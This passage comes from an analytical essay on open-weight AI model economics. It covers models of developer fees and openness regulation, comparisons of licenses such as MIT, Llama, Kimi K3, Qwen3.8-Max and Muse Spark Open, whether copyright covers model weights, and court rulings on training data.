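The fee in this model is the price of the developer's own managed service. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a deployer could instead download the weights and run them itself, or pay another host, but they leave both possibilities out of the model. Their main example is Alibaba, which releases Qwen models and also charges to host them.

The omission matters most for Harvest, which combines full openness with a high fee. If the weights are available to everyone, other hosts can undercut that fee. If they force it down to the low level of 0.5, Harvest earns 2.8 instead of 7.8, which is less than the 5.9 that Defend earns even with no learning. A developer whose customers learn little would then restrict openness, the opposite of the original prediction. The trap would also disappear, because an incumbent forced to open fully could no longer raise its fee.

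Competition between hosts may be weaker than that, as Kimi K3's first-day prices suggested. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage, finds almost no relationship between a model's cost and how much people use it. But the study compares models of different quality, and buyers have less reason to pay extra when two hosts run the same weights.

The theory applies best to a closed developer deciding how much documentation and tooling to publish, or to an open-weight developer whose license keeps other companies from hosting its model. It assumes that the two models are equally capable. It also leaves out training costs and any income from complementary products and services, so it cannot show whether an open developer could afford to train its next model.

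### When a regulator defines open source

The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, so the definition of open source affects developers' costs. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) treat that definition as a regulator's choice in *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*.

In their game, the regulator first announces a threshold, T, and a penalty, p. A developer whose openness, ω, is below T has to bear the penalty, which stands for the cost of the rules that open models escape. Both T and ω run from 0 to 1. The developer and a specialist company then bargain over δ, the developer's share of revenue from a closed model. The developer picks ω, and the specialist fine-tunes the model, raising its performance from α₀ to α₁. Revenue is equal to α₁. The payoffs are:

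- Developer: [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − hα₁(1 − ω), minus p if ω < T
- Specialist: [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)² / ω − hα₁ω

As the developer opens the model, it loses its share of revenue and gets a reputational benefit, ε, instead. It also pays α₀ω to document and release the model safely. The cost of running the model, h, moves from the developer to the specialist. Fine-tuning gets cheaper for the specialist as ω rises and is practically impossible when ω is near zero.

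A developer with a strong model earns plenty without a specialist's help and tends to keep the model closed, while a developer with a weak model needs the help. In one numerical example, α₀ is 0.1, h is 0.05 and ε is 0.1. Without regulation, the developer keeps the model closed, and the developer and the specialist each get about 0.048. Under regulation with an openness threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the developer sets openness at exactly 0.6. Performance rises to 0.27, the developer gets 0.058 and the specialist gets 0.109.

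The two companies need a penalty to reach a deal that benefits both, because without one the developer's promise to open the model would not be believable. In the regulated outcome δ is 0.97, so the developer gets nearly all the revenue from whatever part of the model stays closed. The payoff formula shows that if the developer had that share and faced no penalty, it would do better to close the model, for a payoff of about 0.092. The specialist would then get almost nothing, so it would not agree to that share without the penalty.

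The same policy does less good when the model is strong. At α₀ = 1, a suitable rule leads to more openness and better fine-tuning, but the specialist gains and the developer loses. If the threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the developer pays the penalty and keeps the model closed, which leaves both companies worse off. If the threshold and the penalty are both very high, the developer withdraws the model.

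Qiu and colleagues also give a formula for the smallest penalty that makes a developer comply:

p = T[(δ − ε − h)α₁ + α₀]

This formula does not fit the paper's own example. With the example's values, it gives a minimum penalty of 0.195, but a penalty of 0.05 was enough. The derivation uses the same α₁ for the closed model as for the open one, although opening the model nearly triples α₁. Comparing the payoffs directly gives a minimum of about 0.035. A stricter definition still needs a larger penalty, but a regulator should not use the formula to set the penalty.

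The game also has a single developer, whose only gains from openness are reputation and lower running costs. The developer sells no complementary products and faces no rival whose free model might force it to open its weights.

### Testing the predictions

The easiest explanation to check is that companies release models to sell a complement, such as hosting. If it is right, companies with profitable complements should release more models, and their sales of the complement should then rise compared with those of similar companies that kept their weights closed. If a company that sells hosting released a model and total use grew but the company's share of hosting did not, that would be evidence against the explanation.

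Xu and colleagues propose an experiment to test their own economic model. Application teams would spend randomly assigned amounts of time with one developer's AI model, then adapt either that model or a competitor's to the same quality on a new task. If experience lowered adaptation costs only on the familiar model, that would support learning-based lock-in. If it lowered them about equally on both, Defend and Dominate would lose their basis. Evidence for the trap would also have to show that developers with low fees raised them after a disclosure rule and that use then fell. Claims about subsidies would need a similar check of what deployers pay after the developer adjusts its price.

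Qiu and colleagues predict that if a law set a clear definition of open source, most developers who comply would publish little more than it requires. They support their claim that stronger models are less open with data on 15 models, from Pythia, which had no fully closed components, to Gemini, where 92% were fully closed. But in another of their tables, DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, scores 87.2% on a general knowledge test, while the best closed model scores 87.3%. That table also lists Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 as closed, although anyone can download their weights.

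*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026), the most ambitious empirical test so far, uses data from Hugging Face to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. On their account, developers open their models anyway because they learn from what others build and can use it to improve the next model. This counts against Harvest as a general explanation, since a Harvest developer opens its model for current revenue. Their account also differs from the flywheel of Xu and colleagues, in which the deployer is the one who learns.

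However, Jamison and Yu inferred the long-term benefits rather than observing them. They assumed that developers choose the level of openness that is best for them, and calculated how large the future benefits must be to justify those choices. If some developers were mistaken about what openness would earn them, this method would count the mistake as a long-term benefit.

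## What the licenses allow, forbid and charge for

Xu and colleagues leave rival hosts out of their economic model, but a developer that publishes its weights has to deal with them, mainly through its license. In 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta each licensed a large open-weight model on the condition that big hosts negotiate with the developer. DeepSeek set no such condition, and Alibaba and Meta kept releasing smaller models on much easier terms.

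### Permissive licenses

The MIT License, which has fewer than 200 words, lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the material, as long as copies include the copyright notice and the license text. The terms are the same regardless of revenue, number of users or purpose. DeepSeek V4 is released under this license, so a cloud company can sell access to it without paying or notifying DeepSeek.

Apache 2.0 allows the same things and also covers patents. Contributors license any of their patents that their contributions would infringe, and anyone who brings a patent suit over the work loses that license. People who pass on changed files must mark them as changed. Google chose Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4. It released earlier Gemma models under its own terms, which prohibited listed uses and gave Google the right to restrict use of the model remotely if it believed someone had broken the terms. It is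 unclear how Google could have restricted a copy stored on someone else's computer.

Both licenses predate large AI models. The MIT text covers "software and associated documentation files", and a file of trained weights may be neither. OpenMDW, a license supported by the Linux Foundation and now at version 1.1, is meant for models. Its single grant covers weights, code, data and documentation, whether the developer's rights in them come from copyright, patents, database law or trade secrets. The license puts no conditions on what the model produces. A host has no more obligations under OpenMDW than under MIT, and less uncertainty about what the license covers.

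### Licenses that restrict purposes or users

Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, are free of charge and usually allow commercial use, but they forbid a list of uses. In 2022, the research project BigScience used one for its language model BLOOM, and the image generator Stable Diffusion came with another. Anyone who passes such a model on has to impose the same restrictions on the next user. Both licenses forbid using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. That was a sensible worry about the models of 2022, but the ban applies however good a fine-tuned version gets. Because of these restrictions, a RAIL model cannot be open source AI, even with complete data and code, since the Open Source Initiative's definition requires freedom to use the system for any purpose.

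Meta's Llama licenses restricted users too. From Llama 2 in 2023 onward, a company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate license, which Meta could refuse. Very few companies are that large, and most of them compete with Meta. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* applies the limit to a company's user count on the model's release date, so a startup that grew past the limit later would keep its rights. Everyone else could use the model for free, but had to display "Built with Llama" on products and follow Meta's acceptable use policy. A company that trained another model with Llama or its outputs had to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

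With Llama 3.2 in September 2024, and again with Llama 4, Meta withheld rights to its multimodal models, which work with images as well as text, from individuals living in the European Union and companies based there. They could still use products that others had built on these models, but could not legally build their own.

Alibaba's early licenses were much like Meta's. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT* required a company to request a license once its product had more than 100 million monthly users. Other developers, including Meta with the first LLaMA, have ruled out commercial use altogether. Some noncommercial licenses go beyond banning sales and exclude any use that affects end users, as well as training another model for commercial use, so a free public chatbot could break the terms even if it earned nothing.

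### From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT License with one extra sentence, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *Modified MIT License* reproduces in full. A company had to display "Kimi K2" prominently on any commercial product that used the model and had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. There was no license fee, and apart from the display requirement, Amazon could have hosted K2 as freely as DeepSeek's models.

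The Kimi K3 license, posted on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page on Hugging Face, keeps most of the MIT wording and now names the weights explicitly. It also adds a "Model as a Service" clause, which depends on three things.

First, the company has to be in the hosting business, which means giving other people access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that leaves them "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". Selling access through an API is the standard case. Building the model into particular features of an end-user product does not count, and neither does passing requests on to another host, which is most of what a marketplace such as OpenRouter does.

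Second, the company's revenue has to exceed $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. Revenue from all sources counts, including its affiliates' revenue, so a tiny hosting startup owned by a large retailer is over the limit from its first day. The word "any" may mean the condition also covers a company whose revenue once passed $20 million but has since fallen.

Third, a company that meets both conditions needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 "for any commercial purpose". This covers more than hosting K3. For example, if such a company hosts only other developers' models, it still needs an agreement to put K3 inside a translation app, because it has a hosting service even though the app isn't one.

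The license sets no fee, which leaves the price to negotiation. It requires users to obey the law but lists no other forbidden uses, and it doesn't ban training competing models on K3's outputs. In these respects it is closer to the MIT license than to Llama's.

K3's license keeps K2's naming rule, with the same thresholds, but adds exemptions. Neither the naming rule nor the hosting clause applies to internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products or a "certified inference partner". A company with 200 million users has to show the name if it runs its own copy of K3, but not if it rents K3 from a certified partner. This gives big customers a reason to choose a host that has signed with Moonshot.

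Interconnected, a blog on technology and US–China relations, calls the $20 million line "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. The exemption may not help smaller hosts much. K3 needs more than one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, according to *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (Aleinikov, 2026), and a company that can afford several of those servers and keep them busy will probably not stay under $20 million for long.

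Anyone can download K3's weights, and most people can use them without asking, but large companies need permission to serve the model. One user in Hugging Face's *I was here!!!* discussion thread complained that this makes K3 "not even open weights". The complaint goes too far for most users but is about right for commercial hosts. Moonshot has stopped calling the license "modified MIT" and does not describe K3 as open source, which Willison (2026) notes with approval in *13 posts tagged “kimi”*.

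### Where other developers drew the line

Alibaba set a higher revenue limit for Qwen3.8-Max but applied it to more kinds of business. Forkast reports that companies need a separate license if they run a hosting service or an "AI Work Assistant" and their total revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 consecutive months. The inclusion of AI Work Assistants may matter more than the higher limit.

 

*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes that category more narrowly, as coding assistants. A company that earns $60 million a year from a coding assistant and runs the model on its own servers would probably need no agreement to use K3, because the assistant is an end-user product. At $5 million a month, it would not have to show the name either. To use Qwen3.8-Max, the same company would have to negotiate with Alibaba. A hosting company with $30 million in revenue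 is free to host Qwen3.8-Max but not K3.

The downloadable weights handle only text and lack the million-token context window of Alibaba's own version, so a host that signs an agreement still has less to sell than Alibaba does. The license also requires large products to credit the model, with the same thresholds as Kimi's license. Forkast links the new license to a 7% rise in Alibaba's Hong Kong share price. But Alibaba was releasing new models at the time, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the license.

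Meta's Muse Model License combines a hosting clause with rules that resemble Llama's. Developers pay no fee to adapt Muse Spark Open or ship it inside their own software, according to Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. A company that sells hosted access to the model needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue over 12 months exceeds $20 million. On this description, the clause applies to hosting Muse Spark Open itself, whereas K3's can apply to a company that hosts something else. The naming rule is stricter than Kimi's because products built on the model must show "Built with Muse Spark Open" whatever their size. The license forbids military and critical infrastructure uses.

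Llama's limit of 700 million users kept a few giant rivals from using the model but affected almost no hosts. Under the new limit, a consumer company with a billion users can build Muse Spark Open into its app for free, while a midsize host has to negotiate.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, has by far the highest limit. Aleinikov describes its license as practically MIT for companies with revenue below $10 billion. A limit that high would leave specialist hosts free to sell the model and affect only the largest technology companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. Elastic and Redis had those companies in mind when they changed their software licenses.

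In July 2025, when Willison reviewed that month's Chinese releases, Kimi K2 was the only one with an unusual license. Qwen's models were all under Apache 2.0 and Z.ai's under MIT. By October 2026, all three developers had put revenue conditions on a leading model.

### Easier terms for smaller models

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 alongside the restricted Max model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Meta similarly put its 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, as the hosting company Baseten notes, and the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open under the new license. Companies therefore need to check the license of each model, even within a family such as Qwen.

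The split makes commercial sense. Alibaba says that the 27-billion-parameter model can run on consumer hardware, and even on a laptop in compressed form, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. People who run a model on their own laptops pay no host, so a hosting clause would bring in little. Most users of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model have to rent it from a host, and the developer can ask that host for a share of the revenue. Small models also make a developer better known. Alibaba counts more than 460 Qwen models, 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivative models.

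Smaller models sometimes have stricter licenses than larger ones. When Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 family in 2024, the 3-billion-parameter version had a research license that prohibited commercial use, while several larger versions were under Apache 2.0.

### Three companies under four licenses

The following three companies are invented. A hospital group with $3 billion in yearly revenue wants to run a model on its own servers to summarize records for its staff. A startup earns $19 million a year, all of it from hosting open-weight models. A cloud company earns $40 billion a year, including $5 million from a new hosting service.

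| | DeepSeek V4 (MIT) | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | Free | Free | Free | Free, unless the critical infrastructure ban applies |
| Hosting startup | Free | Free up to $20 million in revenue | Free up to $50 million in revenue | Free up to $20 million in revenue, with a label |
| Cloud company | Free | Needs an agreement for any commercial use | Needs a separate license | Needs an agreement to host the model |

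The hospital group earns far more than any of the limits, but this doesn't matter because it sells neither hosting nor AI assistants. K3's license also exempts internal use, defined as use that does not make the model or its outputs available to third parties. The hospital would arguably lose that exemption if it sent patients letters drafted by K3. It would still need no agreement, because it has no hosting business. But the naming rule covers commercial services with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, and the group takes in $250 million a month. Read literally, the license might require "Kimi K3" on the patient portal.

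The hospital's lawyers would worry about Muse Spark Open's ban on critical infrastructure, since the US government counts health care as a critical infrastructure sector. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 barred the *operation* of critical infrastructure, which probably doesn't include summarizing records but might include assigning intensive-care beds.

The startup can host all four models today, but if its revenue grows by 10%, to $20.9 million, it will need agreements for K3 and Muse Spark Open. If a developer then asked for 10% of all its hosting revenue, the startup would pay $2.09 million, more than the $1.9 million it had gained by growing. If the fee applied only to sales of K3, and K3 accounted for a third of revenue, it would be about $0.7 million. Either way, the startup would be negotiating after its customers had come to depend on the model, and K3's license gives it no grace period.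 Llama's license avoided this problem by applying its threshold only on the release date.

The cloud company's hosting service brings in about 0.0125% of its revenue but changes the K3 license terms for the whole business. Its staff can use K3 internally, but the company needs an agreement to put the model into its office software or shopping site. If it wanted K3 mainly for its own products, it might do better to close the hosting service. With Muse Spark Open, it could build the model into those products for free and would need Meta's agreement only to host it.

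Some cases fall in between. At launch, Meta listed the platforms that sold access to Muse Spark Open separately from the Amazon, Google and Microsoft catalogs where customers could download the weights. A customer who downloads the weights and runs them on rented Amazon servers pays Amazon for the computers, so Amazon seems closer to renting out equipment than to selling the model as a service. That argument weakens as Amazon does more of the setup for the customer.

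Customers of a host may also have fewer rights than people who download the weights. Databricks, a data company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers to use the models or their outputs to train or distill a competing AI system. K3's own license has no such rule. If the hospital wanted to train a small model on K3's summaries, it would be safer using its own copy of K3 in case the small model counted as a competitor.

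### Whether copyright covers weights

A license's conditions have the most force when the user would be breaking the law without permission. For software, that law is copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of an open source license can be liable for copyright infringement as well as breach of contract. The developer can then ask a court to stop the copying.

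It is unclear whether this works for weights. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Feist* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, that copyright requires some originality and that hard work alone is not enough. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work also needs a human author. Moonshot used an optimization procedure to set K3's 2.8 trillion weights, so no person chose any of them. The procedure adjusted the weights to predict text well, which is a technical goal.

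A developer can reply that photographers don't choose each grain of an image either. They choose the scene, the light and the moment, much as model developers choose the data, the network's design and the behavior to reward. This reply is somewhat persuasive for choices about a model's style or personality, but less so for the rest of the network, because the engineers cannot foresee the weights and have no preference among sets that work equally well.

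Copyright protects compiled software, which people can also barely read, but that software is a translation of source code that a person wrote, and weights have no such original. European law has a separate right for databases that took substantial investment to assemble. It fits weights poorly because it protects collections of independent items, and a single weight means nothing without the others.

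The files that come with the weights, such as documentation and inference code, are easier to protect because people wrote them. But a host can often do without them, because free programs such as vLLM and SGLang already run most well-known models with their own code.

Uncertainty about whether copyright covers model weights hardly matters for a permissive license, because users have permission whether or not they need it. It matters much more for a revenue-threshold license. If weights have no copyright, a cloud company could in principle host K3 without an agreement and challenge Moonshot to find another legal basis for objecting. Hosts still have practical reasons to sign. They may want early access to the next model, technical help or certified partner status, and few would want to be the test case. Interconnected reports that Moonshot was already getting agreements from US companies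 when it published the weights.

### What a contract can do instead

A developer can also argue that the license is a contract, which requires the user to have agreed to the terms but doesn't require copyright in the weights. Meta's Llama licenses treat clicking "I Accept", or just using the model, as agreement. The K3 license is written as a grant of permission and has no such sentence. A large host would have trouble convincing a judge that it had never seen the terms, but someone who got a copy of the model from a colleague might succeed.

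American courts also disagree about when copyright law overrides contracts of this kind. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court enforced a license that came in the box with a set of telephone listings, even though the listings probably had no copyright. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court rejected a lyrics website's contract claim over copied lyrics because it was too close to a copyright claim. If a developer sued over copied weights, a court could follow either precedent. A developer that won would normally recover what it had lost, such as an unpaid fee, but would find it harder to get an order making the defendant stop.

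Signing separate agreements with hosts removes most of these doubts, because both sides have plainly agreed, but the US government can regulate a contract with a Chinese developer much more easily than the use of freely downloaded weights. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official whom Interconnected cites, argues that it is unclear whether US courts would let the government ban that use, since a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. With a signed contract, the Commerce Department can block certain technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries, and sanctions could forbid Americans from doing business with Moonshot at all. A US host of K3 could lose the right to offer it almost immediately, while a host of DeepSeek V4 has no agreement to cancel.

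This also puts Moonshot in an awkward position with companies that have not signed anything, because the more firmly it insists that its public license is a binding contract, the easier it is to argue that every download is a transaction.

### Models made from other models

Suppose a developer fine-tunes K3 and publishes the result without mentioning Moonshot, and a large host starts selling it. On paper, Moonshot's license covers this case because it applies to derivative works, treats anyone who obtains a copy as a licensee, and requires every copy to include the license text. If copyright covers the weights, the host needs Moonshot's permission even if it didn't know where the model came from. If Moonshot can rely only on a contract, its claim is against the developer who removed the notice, because the host never agreed to the license.

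Other licenses also set terms for passing models on. Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen RESEARCH LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires people who distribute a derivative model to include a copy of the agreement. They can add different terms for their own modifications, as long as they comply with the original ones. Meta exempts companies that receive Llama inside a finished product from its 700-million-user limit, so a very large company could buy such a product without asking Meta.

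License labels on derivative models are not a reliable guide to the terms. The software company Unsloth published a version of Muse Spark Open converted for local use, and its *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* page still lists the Muse license. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026), a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Max, instead lists the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement as the governing terms and describes the model as ready for commercial use. NVIDIA links to Alibaba's page and may well have Alibaba's permission, but a hosting company that read only NVIDIA's license line could easily miss the $50 million limit.

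Distillation is even harder for a developer to control. Someone who trains a new model on K3's answers doesn't copy its weights, so even a secure copyright in the weights probably wouldn't help the developer. Meta tried to cover such models through Llama's naming rule, and Databricks does so through its customer terms. Both rely on contracts, which don't bind someone who finds a set of the model's answers online.

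### How developers find out

Hosting clauses are the easiest to enforce. Hosts have to advertise which models they offer, so Moonshot can find unlicensed sellers of K3 with a web search. Moonshot may still need to ask a private company for its revenue, but few professional hosts have revenue just below the license's threshold.

A model inside another product is harder to recognize. In March 2026 reports circulated that the coding company Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, whose license had the same naming rule as K2's. Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor in a post, quoted by Willison, and explained that Cursor used K2.5 through the host Fireworks AI under an authorized commercial partnership. Outsiders had worked out which model Cursor was using, but they could not tell whether it was breaking the license, because that depended on a private agreement.

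Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama gives the public an email address for reporting violations and unlicensed uses. Tips can come from employees or suspicious competitors, and sometimes a product's error message names the underlying model. These clues are little use against a company that runs a model on its own servers and shows the results only to its staff. Moonshot exempts internal use, so it loses little by being unable to detect it. Undetected use matters more for Meta's ban on military use, because an army that downloaded Muse Spark Open could run it on a network that no outsider can reach.

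## Training on public data: what courts and laws make of free release

A developer may have no copyright in its weights, but writers, publishers and photographers have copyright in much of what large models train on, and many of them have sued. Unlike closed developers, those that publish their weights can respond that the public, which wrote the training data, also gets the model.

This reciprocity argument has a moral and a legal version. The moral version is about what a developer owes for the material it used, and it can hold even if the training was lawful. The legal version is that courts and legislators should be more lenient about copying when anyone can have the result for free. Either version could succeed without the other, for instance if a developer gives the public a useful model whose training broke the law.

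The moral version of the argument works best for contributions too small to pay for individually, such as forum posts, and less well for professional writers. A novelist sells the same work the developer copied, gets the same download as everyone else, and may have to compete with books the model generates.

### How US courts judge fair use

In the United States, copying protected work without permission is generally illegal unless it counts as fair use. Judges weigh four factors:

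- **Purpose:** whether the use is commercial, and above all whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose.
- **Nature of the work:** novels get more protection than computer code.
- **Amount:** whether the copier took more than the purpose required.
- **Market effect:** whether such copying would replace sales of the original. Judges also consider the public benefits here.

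Free release might help a developer's fair use defense under the first factor, by making the training look less commercial, and under the fourth, as a public benefit. It can also hurt under the fourth, because a free substitute can take more sales than a paid one. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), a nonprofit library lost its fair use defense after giving people free digital copies of books that competed with the publishers' own.

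### Llama's free license in court

Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued Meta for downloading pirated copies of their books from shadow libraries and using them to train Llama. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses but gave up, partly because individual authors, not publishers, usually hold the rights to license books for AI training. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (June 2025), Judge Chhabria ruled that the training was fair use.

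Llama's free license did little to help Meta's case. Chhabria acknowledged the license but found that Meta had ultimately developed Llama for commercial reasons, since the company expected between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion in revenue over ten years. That counted against Meta, though not enough to outweigh how transformative the training was. The finding is awkward for advocates of open weights, because convincing investors that a free model will earn money makes it harder to argue in court that the model isn't commercial.

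In weighing public benefit, Judge Chhabria gave most weight to the creation of new expression, so Llama's ability to help people with their taxes hardly mattered. Training on books probably made Llama better at helping people write stories and software, which "slightly" favored Meta. It would have favored Meta just as much if Llama had been a closed model with the same abilities.

The authors' two main arguments about market harm both failed. They argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but neither side's expert got it to produce more than 50 tokens from any of them. They also claimed to have lost license fees, but Chhabria called that circular because no copier who relies on fair use has paid a fee.

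In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria considered market dilution the plaintiffs' most promising argument. Under this theory, a model harms authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if those books don't copy their text. He expected the argument to win many future cases, but the plaintiffs had presented no meaningful evidence for it. His ruling applies only to the thirteen authors who sued, and he wrote that it does not establish that Meta's training was lawful in general.

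Chhabria suggested that training for nonprofit purposes, such as medical research, might be fair use despite some market dilution. That could help a nonprofit institute such as Ai2, but it would do little for Meta, Alibaba or Moonshot, which release models as part of a business.

### Pirated copies

Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup of the same court had decided *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a case about a closed model. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, then bought millions of printed ones, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup ruled that training Claude on books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent central library was not.

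Chhabria instead excused Meta's downloads because their eventual purpose was training. The law firm Fenwick notes that the judges also disagreed about dilution. Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which also leads to competing books. Chhabria replied that teaching children to write doesn't let a single person generate countless books with almost no effort. His is the stronger economic argument, though earlier cases gave him little direct support.

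Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026. Authors whose books Anthropic pirated for a closed model are therefore getting paid, while Chhabria's ruling gave the thirteen authors who sued over a free model nothing for the use of their books in training. The outcomes differed because the judges treated the pirated copies differently, not because one model was free.

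The thirteen authors tried to appeal, but in July 2026 Chhabria made them wait until the question could go to the appeals court together with other cases, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* page.

### The first appeals ruling

The first US appeals court ruling on AI training, issued on September 29, 2026, went against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions, which have no copyright. To train it, contractors wrote about 25,000 memos and based many of the questions in them on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for the research service Westlaw. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held that ROSS had used the headnotes for nearly the same purpose as Westlaw's owner, in a product meant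 to compete with Westlaw, and that this was not fair use.

ROSS could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). ROSS also argued that its copying would widen access to the law, but it still lost. Giving the product away might not have changed the outcome, because ROSS charged about as much as Westlaw and a free version would have been an even more attractive substitute.

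The ruling may not apply to chatbots, because ROSS's system wrote nothing new and a general-purpose model has many uses besides replacing the books it trained on. Still, Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) treats it as a warning for generative AI developers. Mills goes further and reports that training is not fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. This rule would contradict Chhabria, but Montgomery-Reeves's own summary bases the holding on direct competition and a similar purpose. Authors' groups are also divided, and Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the decision as a disservice to fair use.

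### Whether the weights contain copies

These rulings mostly concern copies that developers made during training. If the finished weights also contain copies of the works, a developer that publishes the weights may be distributing those works.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that any took place in the UK. It then argued that the model's weights were an "infringing copy" brought into the country, because making them there would have infringed its copyright. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025 (*Getty Images v Stability AI*). The evidence was that the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs (Adde, 2026). According to Mondaq, the judge accepted that an intangible file can count as an infringing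 article, but only if it contains a copy.

Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025, as Tobitt (2025) reported, and the appeal was still pending in May 2026.

A week after the London judgment, a regional court in Munich reached the opposite result about different models. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o produced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics, and that storing them in the parameters was itself copying. It also held that the European exception for text and data mining, which allows copying to analyze works, did not cover this storage. The decision was open to appeal.

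The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts had different evidence about what was in the weights. Memorization also varies widely between works. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 short passages from books and calculated how likely it was to continue them word for word. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, the largest version they tested was more likely than not to reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. The figure was 0.13% for a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff against Meta, so a lawsuit by J. K. Rowling could have gone very differently.

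### Why publishing weights adds legal risk

In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models contained compressed copies of books. This did Anthropic little harm because the models stayed on its servers and software filtered what Claude sent to users. A developer that publishes its weights has no such filter. If the weights contain copies, every download distributes them, and US copyright law treats distribution as a separate infringement from copying. Meta trained Llama to avoid reciting its sources, but people who download a model can undo that training by fine-tuning it.

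The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stable Diffusion's weights entered the UK only in the downloadable version, while the web version ran on servers abroad. If Getty wins its appeal, Stability might have to stop offering the download in Britain but could keep selling access over the web, so the law would favor the closed form of the same model.

People who reuse a released model could also face legal claims over its training data. A company that hosts a downloaded model, or publishes a fine-tuned version, makes its own copy of the weights and may know nothing about the data used to train it. The permissive licenses that developers prefer come without a warranty, so the company could not easily recover the cost of a claim from the model's original developer.

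Published weights also make a developer easier to sue. Cooper and colleagues could calculate the probability of Llama generating each passage because they had its weights. An author who suspects a closed model of copying their work has to rely on the output its filters let through, or persuade a court to order access.

### What European law exempts

European copyright law has no general fair use rule, but a 2019 directive allows anyone to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. Research organizations working on a noncommercial basis may do so even if the owner objects.

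Free release helped the German nonprofit LAION defend itself in court. LAION copied images from the web to check their descriptions, then published a free dataset of nearly six billion links and captions. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued. In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled for LAION under the copyright exception for research. It treated the dataset's free publication as evidence of a noncommercial purpose, even though companies could also use the dataset. An appeals court upheld the result in December 2025. But LAION had no commercial product to sell, so the case is of limited use to Meta or Alibaba.

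The EU AI Act gives open-source developers a narrower benefit:

| Duty | Most general-purpose models | Free and open-source models | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
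| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, security and incident reports | No | No | Yes |

Free release reduces a developer's paperwork but does not excuse the developer from copyright law. The Act's preamble explains that publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or about whether the developer respected copyright.

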